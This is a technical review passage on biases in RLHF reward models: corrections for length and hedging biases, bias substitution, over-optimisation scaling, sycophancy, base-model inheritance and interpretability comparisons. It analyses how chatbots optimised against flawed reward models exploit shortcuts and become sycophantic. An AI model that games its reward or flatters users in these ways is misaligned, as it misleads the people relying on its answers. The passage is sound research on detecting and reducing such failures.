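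Hedging passes this test most clearly. In all five models, the correction shrinks the loss from 9 to 31 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The corrected models still mostly favour direct answers where they rank the answers correctly, and mostly favour hedged ones where they don't.

The results for length are nearly as good. The accuracy gap between verbose and concise solutions falls from 34 points to 1 in the DeBERTa model, though that model still can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. The gap falls from 25 to 6 in the AllenAI model, from 12 and 14 to about 3 in the two Qwen models, and only from 7.5 to 5.5 in the Skywork Llama model.

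Results for answer order are mixed. The spread across positions falls from 22 points to 6 in the DeBERTa model but hardly changes in the Skywork Llama model or the smaller Qwen model.

The correction did not eliminate sycophancy. Afterwards, the models still gave in to a wrong user between 18% and 64% of the time, averaged over the four question sets, and on maths questions the AllenAI model's rate rose from 76% to 89%. The correction also removed most of the benefit of good suggestions. When the AllenAI model ranked a wrong answer first and the user suggested the right one, the model switched to it 82% of the time before the correction and 28% afterwards, averaged over the same question sets. The other four models ended between 26% and 29%, roughly what picking one of four options at random would achieve.

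A further experiment by Fein and colleagues helps explain this. They trained linear classifiers on the same activations and measured their AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was at least 0.996 in the four newer models for separating verbose from concise solutions, but between 0.49 and 0.77 for separating agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. If agreement with a wrong user has no clear direction of its own in the activations, deleting a direction can't remove it selectively.

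The correction doesn't transfer automatically even for simple biases. After one direction was removed, a new classifier for length scored only 0.51 in the AllenAI model but still reached 0.77 in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, which apparently encodes length along several directions. A correction strength that helps one model can also harm another. The researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct response and checked whether the label with the highest score correlated with the reward model's own accuracy. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Skywork Qwen 8B model. At the same strength, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork Llama model, which has the same size and training pipeline. At half strength, the correlation stayed at 0.35.

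The length correction slightly lowers average accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Its practical benefit is also small. When each reward model picked the best of 64 maths solutions, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model. None of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. On everyday instructions, the answers picked after the correction did better than those picked before it for four models, but worse for AllenAI's.

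### Can correcting one bias make another worse?

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing the reward for one shortcut can increase another during training, because shortcuts are correlated with one another in the text a chatbot writes. The paper shares several authors with the earlier paper and criticises the probe method, among other corrections.

The mechanism follows from the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting chatbot. The best chatbot under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that answers vary in length and in expressed confidence, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. Let g_L and g_C be the reward per unit of each, and set β to 1. Training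 then shifts the averages by

length: g_L + ρ g_C

confidence: g_C + ρ g_L

If ρ = −0.5, meaning that longer answers hedge more, and both rewards are 1, length and confidence each rise by 0.5. Correcting the length bias by setting g_L to zero makes length fall by 0.5, as intended, but confidence then rises by 1, twice as much as before. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for long answers no longer offsets part of that rise. With ρ = +0.5, the same correction would lower the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

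Whether the correction backfires in this example depends on ρ, a property of the starting chatbot that can't be measured with a benchmark of fixed responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They hold the reward model, the correction, the benchmark and the true reward fixed, and vary only the starting chatbot. Depending on the chatbot, the correction can succeed cleanly, succeed with side effects, replace one bias with another, or overcorrect, and any score computed from the benchmark is the same in all four cases.

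They also tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork Llama reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of response, with four runs per setting. As the penalty rose, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

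The experiment supports the warning more strongly than the exact mechanism. Hedges and explanations take up tokens, so a length penalty would cut them even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. The expected link with sycophancy also didn't appear in training. Eight chatbots gave 14,375 answers to people asking whether they had behaved badly, and the answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, but the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

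Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published length correction by Huang and colleagues. It cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. But in practice only answers to the same prompt compete with each other, and among those the four newer reward models now penalised length, with correlations of −0.07 to −0.23. On maths, the AllenAI model's accuracy at picking the best of 64 solutions fell by 3.6 points. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough about the other biases after optimisation to rule out that one bias had replaced another, and none measured the confidence expressed in the optimised chatbot's text.

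### From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

The two Skywork models built on Qwen3 give the cleanest comparison of size in Fein and colleagues' study, because they share a base model family and a training pipeline. Both also differ from the DeBERTa model in age, architecture and data, so comparing either with it would not isolate the effect of size.

The larger model agrees with wrong users 24% of the time, against 43% for the smaller one, and its rate is lower in all four question sets. Its spread across answer positions is smaller by almost half, and it loses 23 points to hedging instead of 31. But its penalty on verbose maths solutions is no smaller, at 14 points against 12. The 0.6-billion-parameter model also shows the reversed length bias, so size can't have caused the reversal, and the curated data remain the likely cause.

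The improvement on hedging overstates how much the larger model's treatment of hedges has changed. Hedging a correct answer makes it lose to a wrong one only if the penalty for the hedge is larger than the correct answer's lead. With a penalty of 2 points, a correct answer that leads by 1 loses, but one that leads by 3 still wins. A larger model that is better at the questions will have bigger leads, so it will make fewer mistakes even if its penalty is the same. The test with identical wrong answers avoids this problem because only the hedge differs. Averaged over the four question sets, the hedged version scores higher 5% of the time in the smaller model and 13% in the larger, so both models usually penalise hedging.

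The same caution applies to sycophancy. Although the researchers kept only questions that each model ranks correctly, a model can score the right answer slightly or far above the wrong one. The comparison also covers only two models, each trained once, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's retraining experiments showed how much two runs of the same recipe can differ. The halving of sycophancy is probably real, but the 2-point difference on verbose solutions is probably noise.

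### Up to 72 billion parameters

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, with the same training settings at each size. They used up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question site StackExchange, where votes show which answer readers preferred. Whether larger models did better depended on the kind of test.

On tests containing responses that look good but have planted errors, miss the topic or leave the answer incomplete, the loss fell steadily as training data and model size increased. On questions with checkable answers, such as maths and code, size made a more abrupt difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't generalise to any of these tests. The 7-billion model improved a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all of them. On tests of subjective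 preference, more training data didn't lower the loss at any size, and the 7- and 72-billion models were about equal.

Wang and colleagues think style explains part of the last result. The models' choices correlated more strongly with which response was longer than the human votes did, and the same was true of markdown, the formatting used for lists and headings. The models' reliance on both tended to fall as size and training data increased. Some subjective tests reward long, heavily formatted answers, so a model that has stopped favouring such answers looks worse on those tests. When they controlled for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests.

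The model first learned the crude rule of preferring longer answers and learned the exceptions later, which fits what the link counts in Anthropic's HH data suggested. Very early in training, it was right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly level, while the second rose slowly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

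Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models, without the StackExchange stage, on three smaller preference datasets. On OffsetBias, a set of polished but wrong responses, the 7-billion-parameter models made errors on 17 to 21% of pairs and the 72-billion models on 12 to 17%. A tenfold increase in size reduced errors by between a fifth and a third. Extra training data could help as much as size. Among models fine-tuned on the smallest dataset, a 7-billion model that had first trained on StackExchange made fewer errors (13%) than a 72-billion model without that stage (17%). Size didn't help on a test of harmlessness, where the 72-billion models scored slightly lower than the 7-billion ones for all three datasets.

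### Over-optimisation and the limits of size

An older experiment measured the combined effect of all such errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the same number of its judgements, then optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. For picking the best of n answers, the curve was

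R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original chatbot's. (This β is a fitted coefficient and has nothing to do with the penalty in the previous formula.) Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. If α stays the same, halving β lets optimisation go twice as far before it does harm, and doubles the best achievable gain.

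β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to features that predict quality in the training data and stop doing so in extreme cases. Their example is length: if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. A falling β suggests that larger models rely less on such features, or that the features take longer to fail.

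But the experiment can't detect a shortcut that the gold model also uses. If the gold model scored long answers too highly, a small model that copied this bias exactly would count as free of error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out mismatches between labels and what people want. The HH link penalty is probably a mismatch of this kind.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For all three sizes, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about a quarter. They also prove an upper bound of this form on the gain from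 a reward model of any size. However, the proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other's, so a model can't learn anything from the comparisons about responses outside the data. This assumption excludes the main advantage a larger model would have, which is generalising from what it has read.

### Does sycophancy grow with size?

Sycophancy is the one shortcut that some researchers expect to get worse. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. That result concerns models that write text, so it doesn't establish that larger reward models give more reward to such answers.

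In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), training a chatbot against a preference model with 52 billion parameters made its feedback and factual answers more sycophantic, with no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes. A preference model of that size can therefore still encourage sycophancy, but without a smaller one trained on the same data, the result can't show whether the problem changes with size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes trends with scale as dependent on the setting and lists model family, preference data and test design as possible confounders.

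The improvement between the two Qwen reward models is compatible with Perez and colleagues' finding. Fein and colleagues asked questions with a right answer, and when a model scores that answer well above the others, the user's guess is less likely to change its ranking. Questions about politics or the quality of a poem have no comparable right answer. Wang and colleagues' flat results on subjective preferences suggest that size may not help much on such questions.

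Sensitivity to answer order, agreement with factual mistakes and excess reliance on length and formatting therefore all seem to shrink with size, though the evidence for the first two comes from a single pair of models. The penalty on hedging persists up to 8 billion parameters, but it does less harm in larger models, mainly because they answer better. The length bias reversed between older and newer models at both 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the cause was almost certainly the data rather than size. No controlled comparison here shows a shortcut growing with size in reward models. If one does, it is most likely to be sycophancy about opinions. None of these studies tested web links or "Thank you. No problem!", and all the results above 8 billion parameters concern behaviour, so they don't show whether a large reward model that has kept a bias also computes it in the same way.

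## How much of a reward model's behaviour comes from its base model?

Riggs and Brinkmann suspected that reward models mostly reuse the features of their base models. If so, two reward models trained on the same preferences could score answers differently because they started from different base models. Brian Christian and his co-workers have tested this most directly, using one-word answers.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

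Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced exhaustive token search, which scores every token (a word or word fragment) in a model's vocabulary as the whole response to a prompt. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the search covers every token, researchers don't need to guess in advance which answers will be interesting. A complete ranking takes about 128,000 scores for Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Gemma 2. Two-token answers would take some 16 billion scores for a Llama model, so the exhaustive version stops at one token.

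They ran the search on ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. One developer trained two of the ten on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama 3.2 3B gave its highest score to "freedom". But the Llama-based model scored "LOVE" almost as high. It gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25, which put "LOVE" fourth behind three spellings of "freedom". Scores across its vocabulary have a standard deviation of about 1.6.

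The two rankings differ more at the bottom. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggested that training for harmlessness had affected the first model more, and training for helpfulness the second. But both models were trained on the same preference data, so the base model seems a likelier source of the difference. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers think these words appear too often in rejected responses, which would explain why the bias appears with both base models.

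To estimate the base model's overall influence, the researchers measured how well token rankings agreed between every pair of the ten models. They then tested whether agreement was higher for pairs that shared a base model or a developer, had similar sizes, or were close together on the leaderboard. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to this study, reports that sharing a base model explained 27% of the variance in agreement. When one regression included all four factors, however, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the explained variance, and the base model's effect was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). In the best-fitting regression, the coefficient was 0.69 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for base model.

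I would be wrong to read either number as the share of behaviour that the base model causes.

Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and these three hold the highest leaderboard positions among the ten models. No Llama-based model exceeds 8 billion, so the effects of base model, size and leaderboard position are hard to separate. Controlling for position can also hide part of the base model's influence, if a good base model helps a reward model rank highly.

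Reward models built on the same base model can still disagree. In another test, the ten models scored more than 7,000 things, people and concepts as the "greatest ever". Five models put "Unconditional love" first. One Llama-based model put "Sports bra" first, and another, ArmoRM, put "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, which means that two models put about 78% of item pairs in the same order on average.

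The 2025 study also found that common words tend to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, the effect was significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight for "the worst thing ever". Base models give common words high probabilities, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this partly carries over into the reward. The preference data could also be responsible, if people tend to choose responses written in ordinary words.

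### Agency and communion

The follow-up replaced impressions about "love" and "freedom" with word lists that psychologists had validated. Its main list, the Big Two dictionary, covers agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" and "ability") and communion (forming and keeping relationships, as in "friends" and "family"). Christian and colleagues used the same ten reward models and expanded the set of prompts to 54. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, varying across three adjectives, three superlatives and three ways of asking for a single word. Because score scales differ between reward models, they compared the ranks of 263 words.

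For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The reversal shows that the scores depend partly on how the word answers the question, because a model that gave high scores to words like "success" in any context would also rank them highly as the worst thing.

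The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). If ranks followed bell curves, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random draw from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for no difference. The groups do differ, but they overlap a lot. On average, Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Even the Llama-based models therefore ranked more communion words than agency words at the top, and their "preference for agency" exists only relative to Gemma.

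A second word list, covering five moral foundations, gave less consistent results. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed with the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which could mean that each family ranks some words higher than the other does, whatever the question.

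### The same split in the base models

If reward models inherit these differences, the language models they start from should already have them. Christian and colleagues looked up the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned, as answers, to the 82 Big Two nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions showed the same split, including the reversal for negative prompts.

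This is good evidence about where the difference begins, but a probability isn't a reward. To compare like with like, the researchers turned the difference between two language models into a reward. If π₁ is the starting model and π₂ the best chatbot under the RLHF objective described earlier, then

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

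r(x,y) = β log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change the ranking of answers. The formula doesn't require π₂ to have been trained from π₁. For almost any two language models, it gives the reward that would have turned one into the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would make Gemma answer like Llama.

In practice, the raw formula goes wrong on tokens that neither model would write. The example below uses invented probabilities and β = 1.

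| Token | Gemma | Llama | log(π₂/π₁) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 2% | 40% | +3.00 | +0.63 |
| "Love" | 60% | 15% | −1.39 | −0.52 |
| Stray code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | +9.21 | +0.00000005 |

By the raw log ratio, the code fragment is by far the best answer, because Llama gives it 10,000 times the probability that Gemma does. Both probabilities are negligible, so the ratio says nothing useful about either model's answers. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

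½(π₁ + π₂) · (log π₂ − log π₁)

This mixture-weighted score is in the last column, and it puts "Freedom" first and "Love" last.

They checked the measure by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and comparing it with the original model. The mixture-weighted score ranked those ten words highest. One other candidate measure did equally well, but its ranking depended on which model came first, whereas swapping the models only flips the sign of the mixture-weighted score.

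Among the more than 85,000 tokens shared by the real models, "Freedom" had the highest score (0.50) and "Love" the second lowest (−0.39), above only a formatting symbol. The researchers then compared each of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with each of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons. The gap always grew with the size of the Gemma model. It also grew with the size of the Llama model, with one exception.

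The growth of the gap with model size should be interpreted cautiously, because the 21 comparisons reuse ten models, one prompt and two words that had already stood out. The measure also depends on how concentrated a model's answers are. In the invented example, if a larger Gemma model gave "Love" a probability of 90% instead of 60%, the weighted score would move from −0.52 to −0.94, even though "Love" was already the first choice. A gap that widens with size could therefore mean that larger models' values differ more, or just that larger models give the same favourite answer more consistently. These are also all language models, and nobody in this study trained reward models at several sizes to see whether their scores diverge in the same way.

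### How much preference data narrows the gap?

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. One pair of models used the Skywork preference dataset, which has about 77,000 comparisons. Others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The researchers saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search on each saved version.

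In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the first saved version and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma-based model raised the rank of agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy". The ranks settled roughly a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

Across the finished models, the source of the data made little difference but the amount did. The researchers estimate that it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. Larger datasets also meant longer training, from about 1,600 updates for the smallest to 13,000 for the largest, because every run went through its data twice. The plateau in the Skywork runs suggests that extra updates on the same data would not have closed the gap, so the amount of data probably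 matters in itself.

The 100,000 figure shouldn't be used as a general threshold. It comes from two base models and two value dimensions, and the runs used fixed random seeds, so they don't show how much the gap varies between repeated runs. The models were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Full fine-tuning can change a model more freely and might need less data to overcome what the model inherits from its base.

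A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, did not follow the pattern in an exploratory extension. The reward model built on it ranked communion words even higher than the Gemma-based one did. The gap between it and the other two did not shrink during training on the Skywork data and, if anything, grew. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 Unified Feedback comparisons.

Reward models that other researchers had trained first on more than 630,000 comparisons and then on the Skywork data also kept a large gap between Llama and Gemma. These models are unusual because they retain the base model's word-predicting layer during training, along with a penalty that preserves their ability to write text. Christian and colleagues point out that it would be unsurprising if this also preserved the base model's biases. The two models that put "LOVE" and "freedom" first belong to this series, so the best-known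 example of the effect may overstate its size in ordinary reward models.

### One-word answers are an extreme case

People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and preference datasets probably contain few comparisons that bear on the answer. With so little relevant training data, a reward model's scores for such answers must depend largely on its base model. One-word value questions are therefore a sensitive way to detect the base model's influence, but that influence is likely to be smaller when the reward model scores ordinary answers.

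The follow-up cites longer answers from the 2025 study as preliminary evidence that the results generalise. In that study, an optimisation algorithm searched for high-scoring multi-token sequences and again produced phrases containing "LOVE". But the searches it describes used the small Gemma-based model. They show that this model behaves consistently at different lengths, but not whether Llama-based and Gemma-based models still differ on longer answers.

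Older evidence comes from full-length text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

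On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. This was true at every size, both for summaries and for chatbot replies from Anthropic's HH data. When one model picked an answer, models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than models from other runs did, and this difference remained at 3 billion parameters. Training a chatbot against one of the models increased the disagreement.

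These copies had the same architecture and the same source of pretraining text, so some of what a reward model inherits comes from chance differences between pretraining runs. The Llama–Gemma difference looks more systematic, since it recurs across sizes and versions within each family. Both kinds of inheritance make findings harder to transfer between reward models, even when their base models share an architecture.

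Some faults appeared regardless of the pretraining seed. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models, hoping that their errors would cancel. This helped, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. But chatbots trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats, summaries trained for factual accuracy came out too short, and summaries trained on human preferences came out too long. All five reward models made the same mistakes despite having separate pretraining runs, so the most likely source is the data they shared.

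### Base model against training data

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with one software library, varying both the base model and the preference data, and tested them on six skills. Whether the base model or the preference data mattered more depended on the skill.

How well a reward model recognised off-topic answers depended heavily on its training data. One set of reward models started from the first stage of Tulu 3, a chatbot that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B. The best of these trained on Tulu's own preference data got 71% of the off-topic questions right, while the best trained on the Skywork data got 94%. With the Tulu data, starting from a later stage of the chatbot changed the result by only about 1 point. Factual accuracy was higher with the Tulu data (74%) than with the Skywork data (63%).

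For maths, the base model mattered far more than the dataset. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct beat even those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and neither dataset had a consistent advantage. Qwen models are strong at maths, and a reward model that can't follow a solution has little chance of learning to prefer correct ones from a few hundred thousand comparisons.

A description of a reward model's base model also has to include more than the family name. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B descend from the same pretrained Llama, but reward models built on the first scored higher. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train a Tulu chatbot. Some of the highest-scoring ones, built on Llama Instruct, often failed to improve it, while reward models from Tulu's own line worked well. Malik and colleagues don't explain why, but their results show that two reward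 models with "Llama-3.1-8B" in their names can have quite different effects in use.

### Which findings are most exposed to a change of base model?

These results suggest a rule of thumb: the less the preference data determine a feature's reward weight, the more that weight depends on the base model. A small calculation shows how strong the dependence can be. Let w₀ be the weight that the base model would give a feature before it has learned anything from the comparisons. Fine-tuning is limited, so treat it as minimising the preference loss plus a penalty for moving away from w₀:

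L(w) + (λ/2)(w − w₀)²

If two base models start with slightly different values of w₀, the share of the difference that survives training is

λ / (λ + n·p(1 − p))

where n is the number of comparisons in which only one response has the feature, and p is the fitted chance that this response wins. The term n·p(1 − p) is the curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data hold the weight in place.

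The HH data give n and p for two of the shortcuts in Riggs and Brinkmann's study. With λ set to an invented value of 10, about 6% of the initial difference remains for web links (1,139 comparisons, 17% wins) and about 9% for "I don't know" (395 comparisons, 42% wins). For a phrase with 20 evenly split comparisons, 67% remains. "Thank you. No problem!" seems never to occur in the HH responses, so the whole difference remains. A real reward model adjusts all its features at once and learns about rare phrases from similar common ones, so at most the order of these percentages can be trusted.

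On this reasoning, the link penalty should reappear in a reward model built on Gemma or Qwen if it also trains on HH, but the bonus for "Thank you. No problem!" could easily vanish or change sign. Penalties for hedging also look fairly likely to transfer, since Fein and colleagues found them in Skywork models built on both Qwen and Llama. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), also traced several biases to possible origins in the data. The Skywork dataset, on which all four of their reward models had trained, is noticeably imbalanced in several of the features they tested. Such findings may fail to transfer when the dataset changes, rather than when the base model does.

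Findings about values are among the least likely to transfer to a different base model. Suppose a feature for personal freedom raises the score in a Llama-based reward model. A Gemma-based model very likely has a feature for freedom too, since any competent language model needs to represent the concept. It is much less certain how that feature affects the score, or how it ranks against features for love or family, even if both reward models were trained on the same data. Findings about features that track whether a solution is correct may also fail to transfer, because a weaker base model may have no usable version of those features.

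Small reward weights are more likely than large ones to change sign between base models, whatever the topic. If two base models shift a weight by 0.3 points in opposite directions, a penalty of 1.5 stays a penalty in both, but a penalty of 0.1 becomes a bonus in one of them.

None of these experiments shows how the inheritance works inside the model. An ordinary reward model no longer has the base model's word-predicting layer, so whatever carries over must come through the remaining layers. The new scoring layer might pick up a direction that tracks how probable a word is, which would also explain the higher scores for common words. Or the base model might already associate "freedom" or "love" with goodness, and the reward direction might use that association. The two explanations have different implications for transfer. A probability direction would affect the scores of many kinds of text,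 while an association between particular concepts and goodness would mostly affect answers about those concepts. Christian and colleagues leave the question to interpretability research.

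## Do different reward models contain the same features and mechanisms?

Two reward models can share a bias but compute it differently, so behavioural tests can't show whether a feature or its causal role transfers. Nadaf compared the internals of two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B, by running each on about 695 response pairs from RewardBench. Helpfulness, safety and correctness had 200 pairs each, and verbosity had 95.

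The comparison needs a single reward direction in each model, but ArmoRM doesn't have one because it weights its 19 ratings differently for each prompt. Nadaf's library uses the plain average of the 19 rating directions instead. If ArmoRM puts most of its weight on three ratings for some prompt, the average still counts all 19 equally. The results for ArmoRM therefore partly describe a score that the model never gives.

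### Where in the network does the preference appear?

Nadaf applies the scoring layer to the activations after each layer to calculate the score gap between two responses at that point, w_r · (h_A − h_B), and records the depth at which this gap first reaches half its final value. In Skywork this happens at 0.90 to 0.93 of the network's depth, around layer 29 of 32, for all four kinds of pair. In ArmoRM it happens between 0.64 and 0.78, or roughly layers 20 to 25, and the depth varies much more from pair to pair.

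Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's many ratings, but some of it may come from the measure. ArmoRM's preference seems to form earlier where its average final gap is smaller: at a depth of 0.78 for safety (a gap of 0.10 points), 0.73 for helpfulness (0.08), 0.68 for verbosity (0.05) and 0.64 for correctness (0.02). When the final gap is close to zero, a small fluctuation halfway through the network is enough to reach half of it. Skywork's gaps are around a hundred times larger in raw points, and its depths show no such pattern.

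The layer-by-layer curves of the two models correlate at 0.81 to 0.85, but this is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism. Nadaf took each correlation from a single pair, and two curves that start near zero and rise towards the end will correlate whether or not they share a mechanism. For example, suppose one invented curve stays at zero until 80% of the depth and then rises in a straight line, while another does the same from 40%. They reach half their final height at 90% and 70% of the depth, much like Skywork and ArmoRM, and they correlate at 0.75.

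Late formation is also compatible with the model computing what it needs to score a response earlier. Zhang and colleagues, whose reward model puts its scoring layer on SAE features, cut a 28-layer Llama at different depths and trained a reward model on what remained. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 36% with 7 layers, 54% with 10, 63% with 14, 64% with 21 and 63% with all 28, so half of the network was enough to match the full model. In Skywork, much of the relevant information may likewise be present by the middle layers in directions at right angles to w_r, with later layers moving it onto w_r. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues retrained the layers below the cut, and those layers may have learned to do work that later layers do in a full-depth model. Still, the results are a reason to search several layers when looking for a feature in a second model,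 not only the matching depth.

### Attribution and causal tests pick out different components

Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which transforms the activation at each position separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 components. The final activation is the sum of their outputs and the token's initial encoding. The score therefore splits into one contribution per component, which is w_r multiplied by what the component adds at the last token.

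In both Skywork and ArmoRM, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness. The models differed more in how much their top ten components changed with the kind of pair. Any two kinds shared at least nine of those components in Skywork, but only six to eight in ArmoRM.

Nadaf then tested causal importance on one pair from each of these three categories using activation patching, which copied each component's output from the rejected response's run into the preferred response's run. If attribution predicted causal importance, the two methods would rank the 64 components similarly. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The six individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. For the Skywork helpfulness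 pair, the two methods had no top-three components in common.

| Largest by attribution | Points | Largest by patching | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 31 (the last) | 5.60 | MLP, layer 0 (the first) | 30.31 |
| MLP, layer 30 | 1.90 | MLP, layer 1 | 11.53 |
| MLP, layer 29 | 0.91 | Attention, layer 0 | 6.09 |

The early layers are easier to explain. Attribution measures only what a component writes directly into the score, not its effect on later components. The first MLP processes information about which word is at each position. Little of its output points along w_r, so its attribution is small, but replacing that output changes what every later layer computes.

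Nadaf's explanation for the late layers is redundancy. If several components carry the same signal, removing one can leave the score largely unchanged. Riggs and Brinkmann's link features were similarly redundant.

But redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP. Only a rescaling step and the scoring layer come after it, so no other component can compensate for a change in its output. Swapping that output correctly at the last token should change the score by an amount related to the MLP's large attribution, yet Nadaf reports that the late MLPs had almost no effect. The likely cause is that his library copies activations position by position from the start of the text, up to the length of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the copying stops before the preferred response's last token, which is the only position the scoring layer uses. Swapping the last MLP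 then has no effect, however important it is. If the rejected response is longer, the last token receives an activation from the middle of the other text.

The effects of the early layers look inflated as well. Replacing the whole preferred response with the rejected one would change the score by the gap between them, which averages 6.4 points on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Replacing only the first MLP's output changed it by 30.31 points. This large a change suggests that the swap gave the later layers a mixture of the two texts unlike anything they received in training. Nadaf warns that patching can produce such activations.

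The correlations are therefore a poor estimate of how much attribution and causal importance differ in reward models. The two can still differ, because attribution leaves out indirect effects by definition, so finding the same late MLPs at the top of two reward models' attribution lists is weak evidence that the models share a mechanism.

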